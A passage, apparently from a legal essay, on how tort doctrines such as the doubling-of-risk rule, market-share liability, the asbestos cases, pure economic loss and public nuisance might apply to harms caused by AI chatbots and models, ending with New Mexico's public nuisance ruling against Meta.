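| 1.35 | 27,000 | 7,000 (26%) | $0.7 billion | Nothing |
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 (50%) | $2 billion | Nothing |
| 2.1 | 42,000 | 22,000 (52%) | $2.2 billion | $4.2 billion |

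The company pays nothing for 20,000 illnesses, but if the risk rises slightly, it pays almost twice what it should. Both results are bad if the purpose of tort law is to prevent harm. The rule is easier to defend if the purpose is to give redress, since a court should not make a company pay someone it probably did not injure.

Lord Phillips explained the rule's weaknesses in the UK Supreme Court case *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011). He thought a relative risk just above 2 was a "tenuous" basis for a finding because the margin is so fine and the studies may be too small or unrepresentative. The exposure may also have worked together with other causes, such as age or genes. Because a relative risk is an average, a heavy user with no family history of depression may have a much stronger case than it suggests, and another user a much weaker one.

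Relying on doubling is also disputed when an exposure brings an illness forward. If a chemical gives people cancer five years early, a study that counts cases only at the end of their lives might find no extra cancers, although the chemical harmed everyone who fell ill. The *Reference Manual* and the reporters of the third Restatement therefore warn against relying on doubling in such cases. Schachtman Law's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), a post on a defence lawyer's blog, replies that epidemiologists can calculate relative risk separately for different periods after exposure began. That answers the objection only where the available data are detailed enough.

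### Market-share liability

Courts have been most willing to relax the rules for claimants who know what made them ill but not which company supplied it. The leading American cases concern DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 the Food and Drug Administration banned that use because the drug could cause cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it. By then many of the daughters could not find out which company had made their mothers' pills, because some 200 to 300 companies had sold the drug to the same formula and pharmacists filled prescriptions with whatever brand they had in stock.

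California had a rule for cases with two careless defendants. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired towards a companion and a pellet hit his eye. Nobody could tell who had fired it, so the court held both men liable unless one could prove he had not. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the state's Supreme Court decided by four votes to three that this rule did not suit a case where any of 200 companies, most of them absent from court, might have made the drug DES. It adapted the rule into market-share liability. A claimant can use this if the defendants made the drug to an identical formula, she is not at fault for being unable to identify the maker, and she sues the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company then pays in proportion to its sales unless it proves that it could not have made the pills.

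If a daughter's damages are $1 million and one firm had 10% of sales, the firm pays $100,000. If the companies in court had 80% of the market between them, she receives $800,000, because the Supreme Court of California held in 1988 that no company pays for another's share. If 1,000 such daughters sue and the firm's pills injured 100 of them, it pays $100,000 to each of the 1,000. The total, $100 million, is what it would have owed if those 100 had been able to identify it. But no daughter could sue that firm alone, because the same court held in 1985 that 10% of national sales was not a substantial share.

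New York went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989). Its highest court based each company's share of liability on national sales, partly because California had spent years trying to measure smaller markets. It also did not let a company avoid liability by proving that the mother had not taken its pill. If the firm with 10% of sales had made an unusually shaped pill that the mother would have remembered, it would owe nothing in California and $100,000 in New York. The court reasoned that the firm had put the public at just as much risk whatever its pill looked like. The majority accepted that its rule had no logical link to causation in any single case. One judge objected that the majority had abandoned causation altogether and that no other state had gone so far.

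The high courts of Missouri and Iowa rejected market-share liability even for DES, and courts that accept it have applied it narrowly. In *Mullen v. Armstrong World Industries, Inc.* (1988), a California appeal court refused to apply it to asbestos products because they differ in composition and danger. In 2001, New York's highest court refused to apply it to handguns that criminals had used, because the guns differed and so did the manufacturers' conduct.

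### The Agent Orange settlement

Vietnam veterans who sued the makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces had sprayed from the air, faced two problems in proving cause. The military had mixed different companies' herbicide together, and the veterans' illnesses also occurred in people who had never been exposed to it. Seven companies settled the class action for $180 million in May 1984, just before the trial was due to start.

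Judge Jack Weinstein, who approved the settlement, thought the evidence on causation was weak. He later dismissed the claims of veterans who had left the class to sue separately, because they could not prove that the herbicide had made them ill. The fund did not require that proof. It paid veterans who were totally disabled, and the families of those who had died, unless the cause was an injury, such as one from a road accident. About 52,000 people received an average of roughly $3,800.

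The settlement spread a modest sum across everyone who might have been a victim, much as a court could by awarding each of the 27,000 chatbot users 26% of their damages. Weinstein thought courts should be able to award proportional damages in mass exposure cases. American courts have not generally followed him, so a fund of this kind still depends on the defendants' agreement.

### England's asbestos cases

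Mesothelioma is a fatal cancer that asbestos causes in nearly every case. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), men had inhaled asbestos while working for several careless employers, and medical science could not show whose dust had started the disease. On ordinary principles every employer would have escaped liability, but the House of Lords held each one liable because it had materially increased the risk. Lord Bingham pointed out that an employer could otherwise avoid these claims by hiring only people whom others had already exposed to asbestos.

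In *Fairchild* (2002), Lord Bingham limited the exception to the usual rule on proving causation to cases that met six conditions. In brief, more than one employer had carelessly exposed the worker to asbestos, the worker had mesothelioma, asbestos at work was the only realistic cause, and scientific evidence could not establish which employer's asbestos was responsible. The Lords therefore left intact their 1988 decision in *Wilsher*, where a premature baby went blind and a hospital's carelessness with oxygen was only one of five possible causes.

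In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), Mr Barker had breathed asbestos while working for two companies and later while working for himself. The House of Lords held that the exception covered him even though he was responsible for one of the exposures, provided that every possible cause worked by the same mechanism. But it limited each employer's damages to its share of the total risk. Lord Hoffmann argued that someone who only may have caused a death should not pay for all of it. In a linked case, the family could collect only about 17% of its damages because two employers that accounted for 83% of the period of exposure were insolvent, as were their insurers.

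Parliament reversed that part of the decision within three months. Section 3 of the *Compensation Act 2006* makes each responsible employer liable for all the damage from mesothelioma, "jointly and severally" with the others. The victim can collect the full amount from any one of them, and that employer can then try to recover a contribution from the rest.

In *Sienkiewicz*, the trial judge found that light exposure to asbestos at a factory had raised Enid Costello's risk of mesothelioma by 18% over the risk from the asbestos everyone breathes, from 24 to 28.39 cases per million. The chance that the factory caused her death was therefore about 15%. The judge dismissed the claim because the risk had not doubled, but the Supreme Court held that the special rule applied, and the employer had to pay in full. Parliament and the courts were willing to accept this result for one disease with one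 known cause.

English courts take two steps in lung cancer cases because the disease has several causes. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), statistics showed that asbestos at work had more than doubled a smoker's risk, so asbestos was probably the cause. The Court of Appeal then used the *Fairchild* exception to hold his employers liable without proof of whose asbestos had caused the cancer. Each paid only its own share because the Compensation Act 2006 does not extend to lung cancer, according to the At Work Partnership, a British occupational health company.

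### Applying these rules to AI

If the woman whose depression followed months of heavy chatbot use had used three chatbots from different companies, she would first have to show under *Heneghan* that the chatbots together had probably caused her illness. She would fail at this step if their combined relative risk were 1.35. She could not rely on *Fairchild* either, because bereavement, unemployment and inherited risk cause depression in other ways, just as the baby's other conditions in *Wilsher* could have caused his blindness in other ways. If the combined relative risk were 3, she would have a good argument that each company should pay its share, though the companies' lawyers would say that a chatbot that flatters its users and one that keeps them awake at night work by different mechanisms.

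Market-share liability suits her case badly because chatbots are not identical, and even one product can change with every update. She also doesn't need it, because she knows which chatbots she used. DES manufacturers kept no records of who took their pills, whereas a chatbot company usually has a dated log of each conversation. If the logs show 600 hours with one chatbot, 300 with another and 100 with the last, a court could divide damages of $200,000 into $120,000, $60,000 and $20,000, much as *Barker* divided them by years of employment. Hours are a crude measure if a single conversation did most of the damage, but that would show up in the logs too.

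Logs could also give epidemiologists far better data on exposure than anyone had for asbestos. But AI companies hold the logs, so a plaintiff may need a court order to see them, and some will have been deleted.

Many AI products are built on other companies' models. If three apps share a flaw because they run on the same model, they resemble DES more closely, since that drug's makers all used the same formula. But the claimant can then sue the company that made the model, and the harder question is how to divide responsibility between that company and the ones that adapted the model. The EU's Product Liability Directive makes companies jointly and severally liable when each is liable for the same damage. A 2026 Colorado law on discrimination by automated decision systems instead divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed.

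The strongest candidate for market-share liability may be a victim who never used the product. For example, a woman whose voice a fraudster cloned to trick her parents may not know which cloning tool he used, and if he ran it on his own computer, there may be no log of its use. The handgun decision suggests that a court would still refuse to apply market-share liability, because the tools differ and some developers take more care than others to prevent fraud.

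### How jurors divide fault

American juries often have to divide fault in percentages, and they cannot assign any to an AI system because it is not a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested where that fault goes instead. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four invented cases. In one, an AI system deleted a business's data after the man who managed the server ignored two emails recommending backups. The others involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a leaked manuscript and a harmful weight-loss plan.

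Participants first divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) blamed the AI at least once. These participants and a few others gave 97 answers that blamed it. After 71 of those answers (73%), the participant moved some of the AI's share to the victim or the user instead of giving all of it to the company.

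Part of that movement is rescaling. If someone assigns 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, removing the AI and keeping the other shares in proportion gives about 12%, 47% and 41%. In 26 of 95 answers (27%), the victim or user received more blame than rescaling alone would give them. One participant who began with the 10/40/35/15 split ended with 25% for the victim. On a loss of $100,000, that would cut the victim's damages from $90,000 to $75,000 in most states. In the few states where anyone partly at fault cannot recover damages, the victim would receive nothing either way.

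The researchers also told some participants about rules under which a small change in fault percentages greatly changes the payout, such as a bar on recovery for a victim who is 50% at fault. Afterwards, only 10 of 258 answers crossed such a threshold, against 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could make careless deployers and users jointly and severally liable without much risk of jurors inventing fault to help victims. That would protect a victim when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but it would not help in the 23 answers where blame shifted only to the victim.

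Participants each read a paragraph on a screen, without lawyers or discussion, so real juries may behave differently. The 73% figure also matters only if the company should be held responsible for everything its system does, which is legally unsettled.

### Class actions for scattered losses

Most people who lose $40 because of an AI system will not sue, even if the cause is clear. In a class action, one person can sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. To win damages for a class in US federal court, the lawyers must generally show that the questions its members share outweigh the individual ones.

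AI makes it easier to prove many people's claims together in some cases and harder in others. If one program sets the rent for 50,000 flats, a single flaw or unlawful rule may have affected every tenant. But if a chatbot gives 50,000 people bad advice in different conversations, a court may have to examine what each person was told and whether they relied on it. Claims are also easier to prove when a statute sets a fixed sum for each violation. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a class action over pirated copies of roughly 500,000 books. The authors' lawyers could list the books, and copyright law did not require them to prove how much each author had lost from the copying.

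A class action does not supply missing proof of causation. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the US Supreme Court let workers at a pork plant rely on a study of the average time they took to put on protective gear, because each worker could have used the same study in an individual suit. But none of the 27,000 depressed users could win alone with a 26% probability of causation, and federal law does not allow a procedural rule to give them greater rights as a group. Under *TransUnion*, every class member also needs a concrete injury to collect damages.

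A settlement like the Agent Orange one would also be harder to arrange now. In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), the US Supreme Court rejected a settlement for a large class of people exposed to asbestos, partly because their exposures and illnesses varied widely, and because the sick wanted money immediately while the healthy needed it set aside in case they fell ill. Many AI users may be unable to bring a class action at all, because consumer contracts often require them to take disputes individually to a private arbitrator, and the Court has enforced such terms since 2011.

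## Economic loss without physical damage

A business that loses money through someone else's carelessness can often prove both the cause and the amount, but most courts will still refuse its claim. The café owner who lost her takings when the police closed the junction could prove both with the police report and her till receipts, but her loss is purely economic. The cyclist can recover her lost wages because they result from her broken wrist. If her employer loses a customer while she is off work, the employer normally gets nothing.

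### How the rule developed

In 1917 a dry dock company carelessly damaged the propeller of the steamship *Bjornefjord* during a routine docking, putting the ship out of use for two weeks. A firm that had chartered the ship sued because it had lost the use of the ship, though it owed the owners no hire for that time. Two lower courts ruled for the firm, but the US Supreme Court reversed them. In *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint*, Justice Holmes (1927) reasoned that the damage wronged only the ship's owners, with whom the dock had already settled. The dock had not known about the charter until the delay began. Holmes held that a wrongdoer who damages someone's property is not normally liable to people who had contracts with the owner that the wrongdoer did not know about.

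Holmes thought this too obvious to need authority and did not explain why liability should stop there. Judge Benjamin Cardozo gave a reason in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). An accounting firm had certified that a rubber importer was worth about $1 million when it was insolvent, and had supplied 32 copies of the certificate for the importer to show to lenders. One lender, Ultramares, lost its money. Cardozo feared that if accountants were liable for carelessness, one mistake could expose them to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". New York's highest court rejected the negligence claim but let Ultramares try to prove fraud.

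The same court applied this reasoning to accidents in 2001. Part of a 39-storey tower's wall had collapsed on Madison Avenue in December 1997, and city officials closed fifteen blocks for about two weeks. A food shop half a block away suffered no damage but had to close for five weeks, according to the New York Appellate Division (2000), which allowed its claim for lost income. Chief Judge Kaye reversed that decision in *532 Madison Avenue Gourmet Foods, Inc*. The court refused to hold that a landowner must protect "an entire urban neighborhood against purely economic losses", and limited the duty to people who had suffered personal injury or property damage. It conceded that this limit was partly arbitrary. If a falling brick had smashed the shop's window, the owner could have claimed for the window and for the income lost while workers replaced it.

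### The exceptions and their limits

A person who loses money by believing a deliberate lie can sue for deceit, and Holmes accepted that intentionally causing a breach of contract may also be a tort. The exceptions for carelessness are narrower. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a property owner hired a contractor to renovate a restaurant's rented premises. The contractor finished late and the restaurant lost trade. California's Supreme Court let the restaurant sue the contractor, even without a contract between them, because the two had a "special relationship". Justice Cuéllar explains in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) that such a relationship exists when the claimant was an intended beneficiary of a transaction that the defendant carried out carelessly. An earlier example is a woman who lost her inheritance because a notary botched the will. Few people are meant to benefit from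 any one will or renovation, and the defendant usually knows who they are.

Liability for careless statements follows a similar pattern. In 1922, nine years before *Ultramares*, Cardozo held professional weighers liable to a buyer of beans who overpaid because their certificate was wrong. The seller had hired the weighers, but they had sent the buyer a copy and knew he would use it to work out his payment. California set a similar limit in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), where investors had relied on an auditor's report on a company that later failed. The court accepted that their losses were foreseeable, but held that only people the auditor specifically intended to benefit could sue over a careless misstatement.

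New Jersey has gone furthest in allowing claims for purely economic loss. In *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), a railway fire shut a terminal at Newark airport for twelve hours, and the state's Supreme Court let an airline based there claim its lost income. Under the court's test, the defendant must have had reason to know what kind of businesses would suffer, roughly how many there were, how certain they were to be present and what sort of income they would lose. The torts scholar Robert Rabin has called the decision "a lonely outpost", and courts elsewhere have avoided its test.

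Fishermen are a special case. In 1974 a federal appeals court let commercial fishermen recover for the fish an oil spill had killed, but would not extend the ruling to other businesses the spill had hurt. California's legislature later set an income threshold instead. Anyone who earns at least 25% of their income from activities that use natural resources can recover profits lost to an oil spill, without proving fault.

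### The gas leak at Porter Ranch

In October 2015 gas began leaking from an underground storage site in the hills above Porter Ranch, a Los Angeles suburb of about 30,000 people. Southern California Gas took four months to stop the leak. Residents reported headaches, dizziness and trouble breathing, and about 15,000 people moved away temporarily. Local businesses lost customers. Enrolment at King Taekwondo, a martial arts school, fell sharply and did not recover, and a local contractor lost a quarter of its business. Several firms sued on behalf of everyone doing business within five miles, but no named claimant alleged an injury or damage to property.

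The trial judge let the case continue, but California's Supreme Court unanimously rejected it. Justice Cuéllar saw no reason to compensate a business 4.9 miles from the leak but not one 5.1 miles away, or a supplier ten miles away that depended on Porter Ranch shops. Employees who had lost wages could sue next. The claims also had no natural end date, since the businesses said trade would never return to normal while the gas storage facility stayed in use.

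Cuéllar also considered two simpler limits and found that both would encourage bad behaviour. If a company had to pay every business inside an evacuation zone, a ruthless company would have a reason to lobby against evacuation or withhold the data that justified it. If only businesses that closed could claim, a restaurant with a handful of customers left might do better to shut. He admitted that the rule let a person with a slight injury sue but not someone with a devastating financial loss, and called it "the least-worst rule out there".

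### Arguments for and against the rule

The main argument against liability for purely financial loss is that such loss spreads much further than physical damage. An oil spill fouls a limited stretch of coast, but marina shops, their suppliers, the suppliers' staff and the owners of blockaded ships also lose money. Liability for all these losses could be far out of proportion to a small mistake, and might drive firms out of useful activities. The legal scholar William Bishop pointed out in 1982 that the claimants' total losses can exceed the loss to society, because when one shop loses trade, another often gains it.

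Courts also argue that victims can protect themselves better through contracts or insurance. Contracts can work in some cases. The charterers of the *Bjornefjord* could have bargained with the owners over who would bear the cost of a delay in dock, but King Taekwondo had no dealings with the gas company. For strangers, the usual answer is insurance, because a business knows its own turnover, while no insurer can easily price the lost profits of an entire suburb. Yet Cuéllar acknowledged that many existing business interruption policies might not cover losses like those at Porter Ranch, so his argument relies partly on insurers deciding to sell better ones.

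The strongest objection is that the rule lets companies ignore the most widespread losses when they decide how careful to be. Suppose a $10 million valve would remove a 10% chance of an accident causing $20 million of physical damage and $200 million of lost trade. A company liable only for the physical damage faces expected liability of $2 million, so it saves money by not buying the valve. But the expected loss to everyone is $22 million. Even if half the lost trade moved to shops elsewhere, the expected loss would be $12 million, and the valve would still be worth buying.

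Cuéllar replied that the gas company was not escaping responsibility. Some 50,000 claimants had alleged property damage in other lawsuits, and the company had spent about $450 million on remedial measures and agreed to pay another $120 million to settle with local authorities. That answer is fair for a heavily regulated company whose accident also caused physical harm, but weaker for a software failure that causes no physical damage.

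### An AI outage

Suppose a careless update takes a widely used AI model offline for two days. A company that runs an appointment service on the model cannot take bookings. Dentists who use the service lose patients, and a laboratory that makes crowns for the dentists loses orders.

Only the booking company has a contract with the model's developer. Such contracts usually cap what the developer must pay, and American courts are reluctant to let a customer avoid the cap by suing for ordinary negligence. They may treat gross negligence, a more serious form of carelessness, differently. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. Delta Air Lines, a customer that had cancelled thousands of flights, sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge let its claim for gross negligence proceed.

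The dentists and the laboratory would probably lose in almost every state. They could not use *J'Aire*, because the developer did not build or update a general-purpose model for their particular benefit. *People Express* looks more promising, and Cuéllar left open whether the line-drawing problems of Porter Ranch exist in cyberspace. The developer's logs would show which accounts failed and for how long, but those account holders already have contracts. The logs may not show the dentists, who need tort law because they have no contract.

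In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), a contractor's workers cut the power cable to a factory, halting production for more than fourteen hours. The Court of Appeal awarded the owner the value of the metal spoiled in the furnace and the profit on it, but nothing for four more batches that the factory could not start. Similarly, a potter whose AI-controlled kiln failed during firing might have a claim for the ruined pots, but not for the ones she would have made the next day.

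### False chatbot statements and the UK Legal Statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group backed by the Ministry of Justice, publishes opinions on how English private law applies to new technology. In July 2026 it issued *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), a legal statement on AI harms that nobody intended. The statement sets out existing law and does not propose reforms. According to Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), it does not bind courts and leaves out competition claims and the economic torts, such as inducing a breach of contract.

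The taskforce's January draft kept the familiar rule that there is no liability for pure economic loss "unless there is a 'special relationship' between the parties", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts*. In such a relationship, which generally involves a contract, one party has voluntarily assumed a responsibility to the other. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the draft's position remained largely unchanged in the final version. The taskforce is confident that judges can adapt English law to AI by analogy with past cases, but the nearest analogy for the dentists is *Spartan Steel*, in which the court refused damages for profits lost without physical damage.

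A person misled by a chatbot has a better chance of compensation, because English law has recognised liability for careless statements since *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). In that case, a bank gave a careless credit reference, and the House of Lords accepted that someone who takes on responsibility for advice can owe a duty of care to the person relying on it. The bank was not liable because it had given the reference "without responsibility".

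When a statement comes from a chatbot, a court must first decide whether any person made it. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that there is no English authority on whether an AI can make a statement on a person's behalf. The taskforce thinks a court would probably attribute the answers of a chatbot on a business's website to that business, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*. A Canadian tribunal did so in 2024, when Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to compensate him.

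The company behind a general-purpose chatbot is much less exposed. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the taskforce's view that such a developer is unlikely to be "making a statement" to users, particularly if it labels the output as AI-generated and disclaims any review of it. The claimant must also show that the developer assumed responsibility to her. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability for AI* reports the draft's suggestion that a developer would generally need to know that people were likely to act on the information for a known purpose. The bean weighers knew that, but the auditors in *Ultramares* did not know it in enough detail. A shop may therefore be more exposed to liability for a wrong answer from its customer-service bot than a developer whose chatbot gives the same answer to millions of people.

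### Jobs that firms no longer offer

Suppose translation agencies stop hiring juniors because AI does the work for less. A newly qualified translator applies for 200 jobs and gets none. Her loss is purely economic, and she would struggle to prove which job she would have got without AI. Even without these obstacles, her claim would fail because nobody has wronged her. The agencies had no duty to hire her, and the developer took her future work by offering something people preferred to buy, as a rival baker takes customers.

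The dentists are in a different position because the developer was careless, so a legislature that disliked the economic loss rule could let them recover without changing what counts as acceptable conduct. The same is true of factory workers who sued a California railroad for lost wages after an explosion, allegedly caused by its negligence, destroyed their workplace. They lost in 1975 under the economic loss rule.

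Even a much wider definition of harm would not be enough for the translator. The AI LEAD Act's clause on financial injury would not help her, because she would still have to show that something was wrong with the product or the way it was sold, and the product works. California's Supreme Court held in 1995 that interfering with someone's business prospects is a tort only if the conduct was wrongful apart from the interference itself.

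A translator who cannot find work as her profession shrinks may have a claim if she suffered a legal wrong, such as an agency's screening software rejecting her because of her race or a developer unlawfully copying her published translations. Damages would cover the loss from that wrong, but not the loss from the shrinking of her profession. Unemployment insurance can pay people without any finding of wrongdoing, but a graduate who has never held a job would not normally qualify.

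## Public nuisance: harm to a right the whole public shares

The Porter Ranch businesses lost partly because so many other people had lost money in the same way. In a public nuisance case, a large number of people affected usually helps the claimant, because the tort protects rights common to the general public. The claimant is normally a government, which does not have to prove what any one citizen lost. In August 2026 Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court in Santa Fe used this tort to hold Meta responsible for part of a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers. His *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) is probably the closest an American court has come to ordering a remedy for a societal harm caused by software.

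### The stream and the beach

Early cases involved blocked roads and polluted rivers. Everyone has a right to travel on a highway, so whoever blocks it interferes with a right the whole public shares. Other rights of this kind are harder to identify.

The second Restatement explains the idea with a polluted stream. Pollution that only stops fifty or a hundred landowners from using the water on their land is not a public nuisance for that reason alone. Each of them has lost a private right and can sue over it. The pollution is a public nuisance if it closes a public beach, even one that only a dozen people use, or kills the fish in a navigable stream, because it takes away something every member of the community was entitled to do. The 27,000 depressed users of the imaginary chatbot look more like the landowners.

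The interference must also be unreasonable. Under the Restatement, it can be unreasonable because it significantly affects public health, safety, peace or comfort, because a statute forbids the conduct, or because the effect is lasting and the defendant knows or should know about it. Public health is used in this test to measure how serious an interference is, but governments suing over products have often treated it as the public right itself. Most of the disagreement in the cases below is about whether they may do so.

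### Who may sue, and for what

Attorneys general, cities and counties can sue to end a public nuisance. A private person who wants damages must usually show a special injury, meaning harm of a different kind from the rest of the public's. After an oil spill, a commercial fisherman can meet that test, but a family that can no longer swim in the bay cannot. New Mexico's statute is unusual in letting any private citizen sue in the state's name to end a nuisance, but it does not offer that citizen damages.

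Governments face a version of the same rule. When New Mexico sued General Electric and others over polluted groundwater in Albuquerque's South Valley, a federal court held in 2004 that the state could collect damages only for a physical or financial loss of its own, separate from the public's general interest in clean water. Without such a loss, it could seek only abatement.

Damages compensate for past harm, while abatement addresses harm that is continuing or highly probable. In 1974 New Mexico's Supreme Court upheld an order against the city of Hobbs, whose sewage plant had created a mound of contaminated water about two miles across beneath the surrounding land. The city had to improve the effluent, lay new water lines and connect affected customers without charge, but nobody was paid for having drunk contaminated water.

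Abatement can still cost a defendant a great deal, because a court can order it to pay in advance into a fund for work that others will do. A California appeal court approved such a fund in a lead paint case, but held that a public body cannot use it to recover money it has already spent on the problem. This awkwardly lets a government that waits for a verdict before treating anyone claim more than one that started early.

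### Lead paint

Public nuisance appeals to governments suing over products because, unlike in product liability, they do not have to show whose product injured which person, and the conduct of individual users matters much less. By the 1990s states were adding nuisance claims to their lawsuits against tobacco companies, but those cases settled without establishing much law.

Rhode Island sued former makers of lead pigment, which poisons young children who swallow flakes or dust from old paint. In 2006 a jury found three companies liable, and the state estimated that cleaning up its houses would cost about $2.4 billion. The Rhode Island Supreme Court reversed the verdict in 2008. It held that a child's right not to be poisoned at home is a private right, and that many private rights do not add up to a public one. It reserved public rights for resources the community shares and cannot divide,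 such as air, water and public roads. The companies had also lost control of the pigment long before the paint flaked, so they could not stop the harm. The court thought product liability was the proper claim against a manufacturer, and Rhode Island law already made landlords responsible for keeping old paint safe.

Ten California cities and counties made a similar claim and won. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), the appeal court treated housing as a resource a community depends on, much like its water or sewers, and held that the public had a collective interest in children being safe there. The companies were liable because they had helped create the hazard by promoting lead paint for indoor use when they knew it endangered children, whether or not they controlled the paint. Under this fault requirement, a company that had only sold lead paint, without promoting it in that way, would not have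 been liable.

The trial judge had ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion. The appeal court limited the fund to houses built before 1951 because it found too little evidence of such promotion after that, and the companies later settled for $305 million. An obvious weakness in the Californian reasoning about housing is that most homes are private, and the right to be safe in one's own bedroom is more like the landowner's right to his water than the right to use a beach.

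### Opioids

In 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million, the estimated cost of one year of the state's plan to address opioid addiction, after finding that the company's misleading marketing had created a public nuisance. The Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed the judgment in 2021. Like Rhode Island's court, it held that the state had shown no interference with a shared public resource and that the company did not control its drugs once it had sold them. It added that the money would not abate the alleged nuisance, because addiction would continue whether or not the company paid for the state's programmes. The judges also feared that manufacturers could become liable indefinitely for the cost of any social problem linked to their products.

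Ohio's Supreme Court rejected opioid nuisance claims in 2024 on a different ground, holding that the state's product liability statute had abolished all common-law nuisance claims arising from the sale of a product, whatever the remedy. A federal judge had ordered the pharmacy chains CVS, Walgreens and Walmart to pay two counties $650.6 million. Claimants under the statute generally need an injury of a listed kind, such as physical harm to a person or to property. The counties argued that the statute did not apply to them because they wanted abatement, not compensation. Because the decision rests on the statute, it gives little guidance on what a public right is, and it would not bind a court in a state without such a statute.

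The American Law Institute also took a cautious view in the part of the third Restatement on economic harm, published in 2020. Its rule covers wrongful conduct that harms or obstructs a public resource or public space, which is narrower than the second Restatement's "right common to the general public". In its commentary, the Institute considers product liability a better way to deal with dangerous products. But the rule concerns private claims for lost money, so it restricts states seeking abatement less than defendants sometimes suggest.

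Courts have moved in different directions. In a 2025 opioid case brought by the city of Huntington, a federal appeals court accepted that West Virginia law allows abatement to include paying for efforts to eliminate the harm to the public.

### Two trials in New Mexico

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023. Judge Biedscheid split the case into two phases because the state's two claims required different evidence.

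In the first phase, a jury considered whether Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act by misleading young people about the risks of its platforms. On 24 March 2026 it found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. The second phase, a three-week trial in May without a jury, addressed whether Facebook and Instagram had created a public nuisance. The judge kept most of the evidence about statewide harm out of the first phase to avoid confusing the jury, but relied on evidence from both phases when he decided the second.

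The state first had to show that there was a crisis. Survey data indicated that major depressive episodes among young New Mexicans had more than doubled in the decade to 2022–23. The state then tried to connect the crisis to the platforms. Its witnesses relied on internal documents about features designed to keep people using the apps, including a 2018 report that described autoplay and endless scrolling as "addictive-like". Other documents concerned sexual exploitation. In 2020 a Meta employee wrote that the friend-suggestion feature was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the company's rules.

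Zachary Ward, an expert in health and decision science, analysed New Mexico's 2023 survey of school pupils and adjusted for other influences it recorded. He estimated that 26% of the young people with symptoms of depression would not have had them without social media. The figure was 20% for anxiety and 40% for disordered eating among middle-school pupils.

These figures describe social media as a whole, and Ward did not calculate Meta's share. They also come largely from a survey taken at one time, so it is hard to tell whether heavy use makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use social media more. Three of Meta's experts testified that the research does not establish that social media causes mental illness. The judge thought their analysis was too restrictive and that they should have considered the evidence as a whole, including experiments in which people who cut back on social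 media became less lonely and depressed. He accepted Ward's estimates but added that, even without them, the design of the platforms made harm highly probable.

The 26% figure happens to match the imaginary chatbot's. A depressed teenager who sued Meta with only that number as evidence would lose, as the chatbot's users would, but the state did not need to identify any teenager whose depression Meta had caused. If the law allowed a similar suit against the chatbot's maker, the company might have to pay for much of the treatment of 7,000 people it had made ill, even though it owed those people nothing.

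### Many private injuries or one public one

Meta's lawyers compared the company to a polluting factory to limit what the judge could order. They argued that a court could order the factory to stop its emissions and cure the existing harm, but not to close down, change what it made or treat illnesses the emissions had not caused. They also argued that many individual injuries would not amount to interference with a public right. Judge Biedscheid accepted both points but still ruled against Meta. In his version of the comparison, the platforms are the factory, the posts and advertisements are its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children are the pollution.

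The judge answered the objection about private injuries by saying that the harm spreads beyond the people who use the apps. School leaders testified that pupils used social media on their phones during lessons and that staff spent school time dealing with problems on Instagram. A psychiatrist described children sleeping in emergency-room hallways until a psychiatric bed became free. A police commander said that officers needed a warrant to open about three-quarters of Meta's reports of suspected child exploitation in New Mexico, because nobody at the company had looked at them. Schools, hospitals and police are public resources, and the judge compared the burden on them to dirty air drifting out of a factory.

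Strain on public services is a poor test for public nuisance, because nearly every common injury burdens hospitals and police. Car crashes, for example, add to the work of both. Lead-poisoned children often need extra help at school, yet the Rhode Island court still considered their injuries private. If strain on public services were enough, the hundred landowners in the Restatement's example could turn their private loss into a public nuisance by applying for welfare payments.

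The judge's argument is stronger if it is limited to overloaded public services. A boy who has never opened Instagram may need a psychiatric bed and be unable to get one because other children are already waiting. He has lost access to something open to everyone, like a swimmer who finds the beach closed. The judge referred to people's "access to public resources", and found that New Mexico had too few child psychiatrists, school health centres and inpatient places for young people with conditions linked to social media. Under this narrower version, a state would have to prove that the defendant's product contributed substantially to overloading a particular public service. That would exclude many widespread harms, including some serious ones for which people never seek public help. New Mexico's health services were also short of resources for other reasons, so it is hard to say how much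 of the shortage the platforms caused.

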